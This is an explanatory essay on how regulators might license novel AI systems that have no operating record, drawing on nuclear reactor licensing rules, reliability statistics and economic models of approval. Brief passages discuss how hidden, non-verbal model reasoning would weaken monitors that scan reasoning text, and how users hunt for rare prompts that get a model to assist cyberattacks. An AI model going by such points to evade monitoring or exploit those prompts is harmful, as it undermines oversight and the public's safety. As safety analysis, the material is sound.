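# Licensing novel AI systems that have no operating track record

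## Why approval is harder without an operating record

A licence is permission that a person or company must get from an authority before they can lawfully build, use or release a given system. New drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors all need one. People disagree about whether AI systems should need one too, and the US government's actions on AI models in 2026 have made the question less hypothetical.

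Suppose a developer applies to release an AI system built on a new architecture that has run only in the developer's laboratory. The regulator can read the design documents and test results, but has no operating record, which would show how the system performs in real use, including its failures and near misses. Waiting doesn't help, because the system can't build a record until it is released.

Nuclear regulators face a version of this problem whenever someone proposes a reactor that uses sodium, gas or molten salt instead of the water used in existing plants. They have had decades to consider it, and in the United States they have written down what an applicant may offer in place of operating experience. It is unclear how much of their approach would apply to AI.

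### What a licence demands

A licensing authority has to decide whether to approve a novel AI system before any injuries or near misses have revealed its defects. Most other ways to control a risky product need less foresight. A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish test results or report accidents, for example, but lets it release the product whatever the results were. Liability makes the developer pay for harm after a court finds that the product caused it. In a recall, an authority orders a product off the market once evidence of a defect turns up. Liability and recall can both draw on facts that came out because somebody was hurt or nearly hurt.

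Licensing also counts ignorance against the applicant, whereas a liability regime lets a product go on sale when nobody knows whether a hazard exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency's draft guide, *Safety Demonstration of Innovative Technology in Nuclear Power Plants*, restates the agency's principle that nobody may construct or commission a plant until the regulator is satisfied that the safety measures are adequate, and the applicant must demonstrate that they are.

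A regulator can grant permission in stages. The US reactor rules, as reproduced in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), define an applicant as anyone seeking a "license, permit, or other form of Commission permission or approval" from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (National Academies, 2023) describes the two steps that nearly all US power reactors went through: a construction permit, which requires only a general description of the design, and an operating licence, which the owner needs before loading any fuel. This lets building start early, but the regulator may demand expensive changes to a nearly finished plant.

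Ordinary licensing relies heavily on experience. For equipment important to safety, the IAEA prefers designs already "proven in equivalent applications". An operating record shows how parts fail, including in ways nobody predicted, and provides failure rates and real measurements for checking computer models. Standards bodies also use it when they write technical standards. An applicant without a record is therefore usually short of several of these at once. The IAEA's draft treats missing experience, unsuitable computer codes and missing technical standards as separate challenges, each with its own remedies, but they largely have the same cause.

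A good operating record can also fail to apply when a device is used in new surroundings. The IAEA gives the example of the passive autocatalytic recombiner, a device in existing plants that removes hydrogen from the air of a reactor building without needing power. A new design might place the same device permanently in a strong radiation field, where it could slowly lose its ability to remove hydrogen. The IAEA therefore calls for extra radiation tests and perhaps periodic replacement.

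### What would make an AI system new

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents built on them. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Frontier AI has an operating record of a sort, because large numbers of people use these models, and developers and outside researchers have documented many ways they fail. If a developer released a somewhat larger model of the same general design, a regulator would at least know which failures to look for first.

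An AI system has a novel architecture if its internal design or way of learning differs enough from those of earlier systems that their operating records may not apply to it.

Approval is harder if a system keeps learning after release. Developers ordinarily freeze a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before release, so that customers use the same model that was tested. A model that keeps adjusting its weights in use would differ in June from the version tested in March, and copies in different offices would come to differ too. Any operating record it built up would also become outdated as its weights changed.

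Another difficulty is reasoning that the model does not write out in words. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and developers scan that text for signs of trouble. A new model could instead carry its intermediate results forward as long strings of numbers that no person can read. Testers could still grade the final answers, but they would lose a way of catching bad intentions or bad reasoning behind a good answer. The problems that monitors had caught this way in older models would also be a poor guide to the new one.

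Large teams of agents can also be novel, even when each member is thoroughly familiar. Hundreds of copies divide up a job, pass messages, and pick up one another's methods and mistakes. Agents already work in teams, so the novelty is a matter of degree and depends on how many agents there are, how closely they depend on one another, and how much they may do without a person's approval.

Someone has to decide when such a difference is large enough to matter. The NRC applies a rather blunt test to reactors, asking whether a design differs significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997. An AI regulator would have to set its own threshold.

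### Reactors, and rules written for water

A nuclear reactor produces heat, usually to make steam that turns a turbine. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing heat and a few more neutrons, which go on to split other nuclei. Control rods slow or stop this chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. A coolant flows past the fuel and carries the heat away, either boiling into steam itself or heating water that does.

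To keep the plant safe, its operators must control the chain reaction, remove the heat and keep the radioactive material inside. They must keep removing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split nuclei go on decaying. Just after shutdown, this decay produces about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, or around 200 megawatts in a large plant with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts, and radioactive material may get through the barriers around it: the metal tubes that hold the fuel, the steel vessel and piping, and the containment building. At Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Fukushima in 2011, the chain reaction had stopped before the fuel melted.

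The commercial nuclear plants now running in the United States are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry off heat and to slow neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. The water is at around 300 degrees Celsius and stays liquid only under great pressure. If a large pipe breaks, the water flashes into steam and the core loses its coolant. Much of light-water safety engineering addresses that possibility through strong pipes and vessels, emergency cooling, and a massive concrete containment to hold what escapes.

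US nuclear rules developed around light-water reactors because those were the reactors companies built. In explaining how it came to write *Part 53*, a newer, optional rulebook for any type of reactor, the NRC quotes its 2012 statement to Congress that the safety philosophy behind its regulations applies to every technology, but that their "specific and prescriptive aspects" clearly concern light-water plants. The older rules remain in force alongside the new ones. In 2026 the NRC proposed a wider overhaul, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would, among many other changes, loosen some of the wording written for light-water reactors.

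So a developer using a different coolant faces rules that cover hazards its design doesn't have and omit some that it does. Several of the new designs run near atmospheric pressure, which rules out a violent loss of coolant. Some vendors argue that, because of this and their reactors' smaller radioactive inventories, they should not have to build the concrete containment. But sodium burns in air and reacts with water, and the National Academies note that leaks and fires have plagued many earlier sodium-cooled plants. Molten salt can corrode its pipes or freeze in them. In helium-cooled reactors, impurities in the gas can shorten the life of components such as heat exchangers, and the IAEA acknowledges that engineers have struggled to account for the combined corrosion effects.

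These reactor designs have some operating history, but far less than light-water reactors, and the plants that companies now propose differ from the old ones. In a 2019 letter, which the National Academies quote, the NRC's safety advisers warned against believing that new designs are perfect, especially those meant to eliminate the main ways existing plants fail. "Nature provides surprises," they wrote. Their warning counts against judging a novel system by the old faults it avoids, because people learned of those faults by operating earlier systems, and the new one has not yet operated enough to reveal its own.

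In October 2026, NRC staff completed the *Final Safety Evaluation Related to the Long Mott Energy, LLC, Construction Permit* (2026), a review of four gas-cooled reactors that would supply electricity and steam to a Dow chemical plant in Texas. The staff recommended that the Commission make the safety findings for a construction permit. They based this on a preliminary design, finding reasonable assurance that the final design would conform to its design basis with adequate margin.

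### What may stand in for experience

In the US, section 50.43(e) of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) governs the evidence needed for new reactor designs. The provision, found in the eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*, applies to designs that differ significantly from pre-1997 light-water designs, and to any that rely on "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" for their safety functions. Passive means work without a pump, for example by gravity or natural circulation. The provision doesn't cover applications for construction permits, so the Long Mott project can get permission to build first and will have to meet this requirement when its owner asks to operate.

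Under paragraph (e)(1) the applicant must satisfy three conditions together.

- **Each safety feature works.** The applicant must have demonstrated the performance of every safety feature through "analysis, appropriate test programs, experience, or a combination thereof".
- **The features work together.** By the same kinds of evidence, the applicant must show that the effects of the safety features on one another are acceptable.
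- **The analytical tools deserve trust.** There must be enough data on the safety features to assess the tools behind the safety analysis. The data must span a sufficient range of normal running, disturbances and specified accident sequences, and must include the settled state that a core reaches after repeated refuelling.

A vendor might claim that air rising naturally past the reactor vessel will remove the heat after a shutdown. Analysis would use a computer model to predict the temperatures. A test programme might measure them in a mock-up of the vessel with electric heaters inside. Experience might come from a similar cooling system at another plant. The condition on interactions exists because a feature can pass all these checks and still cause problems when combined with other features. In a molten-salt reactor, for example, a cooling system that works too well might freeze the salt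 in a pipe that must stay open for another safety feature to work.

Read alone, the condition on individual features would let an applicant through on analysis alone. The condition on data mostly prevents this. A computer model can have no internal errors and still be wrong about how sodium behaves, and the only way to find out is to compare it with measurements, including some from conditions close to those of an accident. So an applicant may substitute analysis for experience of the whole plant, but still needs some physical measurements to support it.

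The IAEA has a similar requirement for unproven designs, though its list of acceptable evidence differs somewhat. It allows supporting research programmes, performance tests with specific acceptance criteria, or operating experience "from other relevant applications", so experience from elsewhere can count when the design itself has none. The IAEA also expects tests before the new feature enters service and monitoring afterwards, to check that the plant behaves as predicted.

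An applicant who cannot meet paragraph (e)(1) can instead meet (e)(2) through acceptable testing of a prototype plant, on which the NRC may impose extra protections. *A Regulatory Review Roadmap for Non-Light Water Reactors*, a 2017 staff guide, states that the applicant chooses first, though the NRC may conclude during its review that the other data are insufficient and that the first plant must serve as a prototype.

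The NRC added a further paragraph, 50.43(f), in a final rule that Patel (2026), in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*, dates to 22 October 2026. It lets an applicant cite an earlier authorisation of the same design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, provided that the design has been tested and has been shown to be able to function safely. According to the rule's preamble, the applicant must still explain how that authorisation satisfies 50.43(e) and address any change in the design, the site or the hazards. The rule seems to let applicants reuse another authority's review of the existing kinds of evidence, rather than introduce a new kind.

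The discussion below first covers how much an operating record can prove and what standard a regulator should hold an unfamiliar design to. It then covers analysis, tests, prototypes and the experience of other systems, which are the kinds of evidence that 50.43(e) names, though here prototypes come before experience. For each kind, it describes what nuclear engineers do, then what AI developers and evaluators do.

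A reactor's behaviour follows from physical laws that engineers knew before they designed it, whereas developers learn much of an AI model's behaviour by testing it after training. A reactor design can take years to license and the plant then runs for decades, while AI developers replace their leading models within months. Reactor safety analysis deals mostly with accidents caused by broken equipment, operator error, floods and earthquakes, and separate security rules cover sabotage. With AI, much of the harm that regulators worry about would come from people who deliberately use a working system to do damage, and who will try something else if the first attempt fails.

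## What statistics and economic models say about approving the untried

Even a long operating record with no accidents usually proves less than people expect, so a regulator looking for a substitute should first ask how much a record would have proved.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system goes through n independent trials, and in each one it fails with the same unknown probability p. It gets through a single trial with probability 1 − p, so it gets through all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run of any length is very unlikely. After seeing a clean run, we can therefore rule out the values of p that would have made it a fluke. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

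(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system has zero failures in n trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the failure rate. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. The 95 per cent confidence means that a system with a worse failure rate would fail at least once in 95 per cent or more of such tests. It doesn't mean that this particular system has a 95 per cent chance of being better than 3/n, because that chance also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test.

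Suppose a regulator wants operating experience to prove that a reactor design suffers core damage (fuel overheating badly enough to fail) less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). Setting 3/n equal to 1/10,000 gives 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take a hundred identical plants three centuries. A single accident during that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years. No reactor design has nearly that much experience, so regulators have never relied on the operating record alone, even for familiar water-cooled plants.

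Suppose an AI model completes a million test runs without one seriously harmful result. The failure rate could still be 3 in a million. If people then use the model a billion times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 serious failures a day. To bring that figure down to one a day, testers would need three billion clean runs. In general, to be 95 per cent confident that a system will average less than one failure over some amount of use, testers need about three times that amount of clean testing.

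### Why testing runs out

Software engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that an airliner's critical systems suffer a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours. This requirement is not excessive, because it still leaves roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

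They then use Bayesian inference, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in, to work out what a failure-free test shows someone who begins with no opinion about the failure rate. For this observer, after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. So a thousand hours without failure gives only an even chance of surviving another thousand, and an even chance of surviving a billion more requires a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

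Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns in reliability. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. After testers remove them, the remaining faults are hard to find, and fixing each one improves reliability only a little. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

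Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for an average of about ten billion hours before it fails. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait about 114 years for the first failure.

Butler and Finelli also looked at a popular remedy, having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason,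 which is that some inputs are harder than others, so every team's program is more likely to fail on them.

Regulators differ in how much statistical evidence they require. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Western aviation authorities don't ask for statistical proof that design faults are rare enough, and accept evidence that the developer followed good practice. The British nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good production and also for independent checks, including statistical tests. Under British guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looks. This limit keeps the claim low enough to check, since by the rule of three about 30,000 tests without a failure would support it, which is feasible.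 The plant has to get the rest of its safety from separate protective systems.

### What earlier evidence is worth

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and this prior evidence should reduce the testing they need. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates the size of that reduction for self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is at least that safe, the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had published the same figure.

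Zhao and colleagues let the assessor start with a limited belief, such as being 90 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. They then assume the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with it. In this example, they assign the other 10 per cent to a car only just worse than human drivers, because that is the hardest kind of bad car to detect. The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour and needs odds of 19 to 1, or 95 per cent confidence. Improving the odds by that factor of about 2.1 takes 69 million clean miles.

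If the assessor starts only 10 per cent confident, the odds are 9 to 1 against and must improve by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. Compared with the simple rule, then, strong prior evidence cut the testing to a quarter and weak prior evidence increased it.

Somebody also has to justify the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification might come from simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods because they don't use machine learning. Frontier AI has few equivalent backups, and many of the filters that developers put around their models rely on machine learning themselves.

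An updated system also needs new evidence of its safety. Suppose the first version of a car has driven 69 million clean miles, and the maker is 99 per cent sure that the second version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues find that the second version still needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If the maker is only 80 per cent sure, the second version needs about 170 million, more than the first version drove. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months would have to repeat this calculation for each new model.

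Evidence from one setting can raise confidence about another only up to a limit. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving car has handled 200 scenarios without failure in its new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an earlier setting raises confidence from about 84 to about 90 per cent. Confidence then levels off, even with more driving in the old setting, at a point that depends partly on the assessor's starting beliefs.

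The quality of the records matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. It shows that if the log doesn't record which kind of failure happened, even an assessor who is trying to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. AI test results that record only a pass or a fail could mislead in the same way.

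### How AI testing compares

AI has one advantage: testers can run many trials quickly. Butler and Finelli made an exception to their pessimism for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, a testing target that would take over a million years in normal use takes 16 days. AI evaluators are often in a similar position. Unlike testers of a reactor core, they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, put it in rare situations one after another, and return it to exactly the same starting point to try again.

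Someone still has to decide whether each result was acceptable, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than the run itself. An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job, and a harmful step may look much like the others.

A million test runs may amount to fewer than a million independent trials. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, builds its test cases from 76 source tasks. It calculates margins of error by resampling whole tasks rather than single runs, because cases that share a task may have similar results. In the extreme case, every run of a task gives the same result, and the benchmark provides only 76 independent trials. A perfect score would then be consistent with a failure rate of about 4 per cent, however many times each task was run.

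If an assessor can't rule out correlation between test runs, more clean runs can reduce confidence that the system is as reliable as required, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Failures that come in clusters leave long clean stretches between them, so a very long clean stretch could come from a system that is slightly worse than required and fails in bursts.

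The rule of three is also valid only if the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that test inputs must be statistically representative, and that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Before a new AI model is released, nobody knows what people will ask of it, and their requests will change once they learn what it can do.

I think a bigger problem is that some users look for failures on purpose. Suppose one prompt in ten billion gets a model to help with a cyberattack when it would normally refuse. A million random tests would almost certainly miss that prompt. But attackers don't choose prompts at random, and once they find one that works, they can use it repeatedly and publish it. The failure rate then depends on how hard people search, and 3/n gives almost no information about it. Testers have to search too, which is why many AI capability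 evaluations look more like attempted break-ins than random sampling.

Finally, every copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that defeats one copy will usually defeat the others. Even a correct average failure rate can therefore mislead. A rate of 3,000 failures a day might mean 3,000 unrelated failures every day, or none for a hundred days and then 300,000 at once. Reactors of the same design can share a flaw too, but an input that defeats a model can be posted online and used against every copy within an hour. A developer who uses a second model to check the first has the problem that Knight and Leveson found, probably in a worse form if both models learned from much the same data.

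### Claiming less, and releasing in steps

If nobody can prove that a system will be safe for its whole life, a regulator could ask for confidence about only the next few months. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains aircraft approval this way. An aircraft type might make 1,000 test flights before certification and hundreds of millions of flights over its life. But the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. Those months supply evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and give formulas for how fast a fleet can grow without exceeding a chosen risk.

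Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of how quickly use could expand. If someone with no prior knowledge wants a 90 per cent chance of getting through the next stage without failure, that stage can be at most one ninth as long as all the experience so far. Going from a million uses to a billion would take 66 such stages, and the chance of completing them all without a failure would be only about one in a thousand.

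That is a very pessimistic starting point, but it shows what release in steps can achieve. The steps make it likely that the first failure comes early, while few people are using the system and the regulator can still stop the release, but they don't by themselves make the system safer. Release in steps is a good approach if society can absorb and then correct the first failure, and a poor one if that failure could be a catastrophe.

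### Economic models of approval

Economists have modelled the regulator's choice directly, and their results also depend heavily on whether harm can be reversed. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models one developer over two periods. The developer's AI system benefits its buyers but may harm the whole population, by an unknown amount that grows with the number of users. In the first period the developer can sell to everyone or only to a trial group. A larger group gives a better chance of learning how serious the harm is. In the second period the developer either sells the system or withdraws it, and withdrawal ends the harm completely.

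In this model, the developer bears at most a tiny share of the harm and expects less harm than society does, so without regulation it releases its system too widely and too soon.

If a developer and society agreed about the risk, making the developer pay for all the damage would lead it to make the socially best choice. But a developer that believes its system is harmless expects to pay nothing, so liability doesn't deter it. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. However, the right tax also depends on what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be worried to pay less.

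Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule works even when the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator limits the first release to a trial of a set size, then reviews the results and either approves the system or orders its withdrawal. The rule still works under limited liability, where a company cannot pay more than it earns. Holding the developer liable for damage does not work in that case, because the developer ignores any damage beyond what it could be made to pay.

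The taxes that fail here charge the same rate for every user. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax could match the two-stage rule by confiscating the revenue of any developer that departs from the best choice, but such a tax seems to me equivalent to a licence. A more serious limitation is that they judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the same rule will keep useful systems off the market or let dangerous ones through.

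The result changes when release is irreversible. A trial then has no purpose, because nobody can act on what it reveals, so the regulator compares expected benefits with expected harms and permits or forbids the system. A company can switch off an AI system that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of the weights once it has published them. Even switching off a system does nothing about a pathogen that someone has already designed with its help. The economic model also assumes that a small trial does proportionately small harm, but one malicious user in a trial group could cause far more.

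In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the regulator can learn only by releasing the system to someone. If laboratory tests or analysis could reveal part of the harm, the regulator could also wait for the results. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) includes this kind of learning. In its model, somebody pays for experiments before an activity begins, learning continues after it starts, perhaps at a different speed, and enough bad news leads to withdrawal.

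They find that regulators who require authorisation should grant it leniently. They would protect an activity from liability if it brings large benefits to other people, since lawsuits might discourage it. Where those benefits are small, they would use liability to restrain excessive experimentation. The case for leniency looks much weaker if withdrawal comes too late to help. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study an activity whose effects appear only once it is under way and that is costly to undo, such as a merger. They show that a regulator should sometimes commit in advance never to reopen an approval, and they work out when.

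In Acemoglu and Lensman's (2024) model, society learns about the risk of disaster as time passes, whether or not it adopts the technology. Waiting has value because of this, and because industries that have adopted the technology may find it hard to go back. The best path is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and then faster as the danger fails to appear. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption, because a more productive technology would also do more damage. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* also finds that a single rule for all industries is generally not enough.

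Guerreiro and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which society learns about the harm by using the technology. That can justify faster adoption if adoption is reversible. Which model fits depends on the harm. When a chatbot gives bad tax advice, its maker can notice and correct the mistakes, and wide use is probably the quickest way to find them. The risk that an AI system could help someone release a pathogen is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's case, except that a regulator won't learn much by waiting unless somebody runs tests in the meantime.

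## Safety criteria that do not depend on the design

All of these economic models assume that somebody can say how much harm is too much. A licensing authority has to write that limit down before it sees the design, and the wording affects which designs can pass.

A prescriptive rule specifies the equipment a reactor must have, such as two electric pumps that can each send a stated flow of water to the core. An inspector can check this quickly, but a reactor cooled by naturally rising air does not need the pumps, so its developer must install them anyway or apply for an exemption. A performance criterion instead sets a required result, such as a limit on the radiation dose that anyone at the site boundary may receive after an accident. *A Viable Licensing Pathway for New Reactors* (2026), by the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that favours nuclear power, compares prescriptive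 rules to a law that every vehicle must have four wheels, which suits cars but excludes motorcycles.

These criteria leave applicants free to choose a design, but make it harder to prove that the design complies. If a rule requires a certain number of pumps, anyone can check by counting them. To show that a dose will stay below a limit, an applicant has to work out what could go wrong, how much radioactive material would escape, and how much of it would reach people.

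### How safe is safe enough

US law sets a very general standard for reactor safety. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the regulator must find that a reactor will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress didn't define the phrase. It left the regulator to give the words practical meaning, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025.

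For two decades nuclear regulators relied on engineering judgement. They imagined bad accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required several barriers between the fuel and the public. They didn't say how much risk remained, and nobody had a method for calculating it for a water-cooled plant until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

In 1973 the regulator's staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, counting an accident as serious if it exceeded the dose limits in the siting rules. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the regulator's independent safety advisers, proposed the same frequency. But the committee's standard was much looser, because it applied to a far worse kind of accident, one with consequences like the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

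After the Three Mile Island accident, the committee drafted a fuller set of trial goals and sent them to the NRC in 1980. Each goal had two numbers, a limit that no plant could exceed and a lower level to aim for. The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that kills 1,000 people then counts as about 4,000 deaths, while 1,000 accidents that kill one person each still count as 1,000.

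The final safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986 compare the risks from a nuclear plant with the other risks people face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes. These quantitative health objectives come to about 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for cancer.

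Designers found those figures hard to use because a death comes at the end of a long chain of events. So the commissioners also endorsed an intermediate figure, a probability of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which the NRC called a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for accident prevention. In a fleet of 100 reactors, that allows one such accident a century on average. A plant that only just meets the benchmark will also meet the goal for prompt deaths if its other barriers keep the average neighbour's chance of being killed below 1 in 200 if core damage occurs.

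The goals have never had the force of regulation, though the NRC acknowledges that they influenced many of its decisions. According to an NRC staff paper (1997), the Commission meant them for judging regulations and other general questions, not for deciding whether a particular plant could run. The NRC (1998) also noted that the goals cover only health risk and not land contamination, which Chernobyl had shown can be one of the main losses to society.

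### What Part 53 asks of an applicant

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a technology-inclusive rulebook by the end of 2027. The agency proposed Part 53 in October 2024 and received 915 comments in 152 submissions. According to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), the commissioners approved the final rule on 25 March 2026, more than a year ahead of the deadline. It took effect on 29 April.

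The final text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), contains one fixed numerical limit for accidents. For design-basis accidents, a set of serious accidents that the applicant must analyse pessimistically, a person on the boundary of the site's exclusion area must not receive more than 25 rem in any two hours. The same limit applies at the outer edge of a wider zone with few residents, over the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The rem is a unit of radiation dose. An average American receives roughly 0.6 rem a year from all sources, so 25 rem is about 40 years' worth.

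For all other licensing basis events, the applicant must show that equipment and staff can cope, that there is defence in depth, and that the total risk is acceptable. The applicant must propose "comprehensive risk metrics", which add up the risk from the whole plant, and a target for each, and the NRC decides whether to accept them. The applicant also proposes the criteria for judging single event sequences. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) described the requirement for comprehensive metrics, while it was still a proposal, as a departure from how the NRC had used risk measures before.

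The rule does not include the 1986 goals because the commissioners had rejected a version that did. In its replies to the public comments, the NRC (2026) treats the health objectives as one acceptable choice among others. It also gives a technical reason for not relying on the core-damage benchmark. The fuel in a molten-salt reactor is already liquid, so it may be impossible to define "core damage" meaningfully. The benchmark was based on a solid-fuelled core, which makes it a less general measure of safety than it appeared to be.

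The applicant works down from the dose limit and the risk targets. The primary safety function is the same for every plant: to limit the release of radioactive material. The applicant identifies the further functions that its design needs, such as removing heat or preventing a chemical reaction. It then identifies the equipment and human actions that perform each function, and sets a measurable standard for each piece of equipment. The applicant can use much the same kinds of evidence as under section 50.43(e) to show that equipment meets its standard.

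Requirements for equipment depend on its importance to safety. Equipment that the applicant relies on to meet the 25 rem limit is "safety-related" and must satisfy the full nuclear quality-assurance rules. A middle class covers equipment that matters for overall risk or for defence in depth, and it may be subject to only selected quality rules. All other equipment can be ordinary commercial grade.

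The NRC's new framework for reactors drops several familiar requirements. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, these include the general design criteria, which set out principles for water-cooled plants, and the separate assessment of an aircraft crash. Applicants must instead look for the hazards that matter to their own design. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC also removed the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable", which in the draft would have required operators to keep reducing public doses below the limit where they reasonably could. The limits on doses from normal operation still apply.

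Other late changes have made descriptions of the draft misleading. The proposal required a probabilistic risk assessment, which lists chains of failures and estimates the frequency and consequence of each. The final rule also accepts "other systematic risk evaluations", which helps designs that lack the failure data such an assessment needs. The draft also barred the safety analysis from relying on any single feature to deal with events other than design-basis accidents, but the final text bars only exclusive reliance on one.

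The Union of Concerned Scientists, which wants stricter nuclear regulation, objected that the rule's comprehensive metrics are too vague and subjective to ensure that new reactors will be as safe as existing ones. The Breakthrough Institute, which wants easier licensing, also complains that the rule never defines "safe enough". It expects most applicants to use the established benchmarks instead, which would make them an unwritten standard.

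The NRC replies that no single requirement has ever determined whether a plant is safe enough, under the old rules or the new. It says adequate protection comes from meeting all the requirements together, and that anyone who wants certainty can use the health objectives. That answer is reasonable for applicants but less satisfying for a neighbour of the plant, who may find that two developers measured their risk differently and that nobody can say which reactor is safer. The NRC also declined to say which is safer, explaining that it doesn't establish safety by comparing reactors.

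One commenter, Tom Gurdziel, proposed that a small panel of specialists judge each new type of reactor until it had five to seven years of operating experience, and that Part 53 apply only after that. The NRC agreed that first-of-a-kind designs will be hard to review, but said that early meetings with applicants and later inspections could largely deal with the problem. Neither provides the missing operating experience, and applicants still need evidence that their designs meet the technology-neutral criteria.

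### Containment without a containment building

The concrete containment around a water-cooled reactor is meant to limit the release of radioactive material in an accident. Under a performance criterion, the regulator has no reason to require that building if a design can limit the release in another way. Engineers call the alternative functional containment, meaning a barrier or set of barriers that together keep radioactive material from reaching the environment. NRC staff set out criteria for it in 2018, and the approach fits easily into Part 53.

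The gas-cooled reactors planned for Long Mott show how design-independent safety criteria work. Their fuel consists of tiny uranium-bearing kernels, each wrapped in layers of carbon and silicon carbide. These coatings hold in nearly all the radioactive material up to about 1,600 degrees Celsius. Each graphite ball contains thousands of these particles, and the balls sit in a vessel full of helium. The building around the vessel isn't designed to hold high pressure.

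An applicant would start from the 25 rem limit and calculate how much material could escape without exceeding it. That amount determines what share of the fuel particles may fail. Because the coatings fail more often as they get hotter, that share sets a maximum fuel temperature, which in turn sets requirements for the systems that remove heat. The applicant then has a list of measurable standards that replace the containment building, and must support each one with evidence. Much also depends on manufacturing quality, because a badly made batch of particles would leak at temperatures that a good batch would survive.

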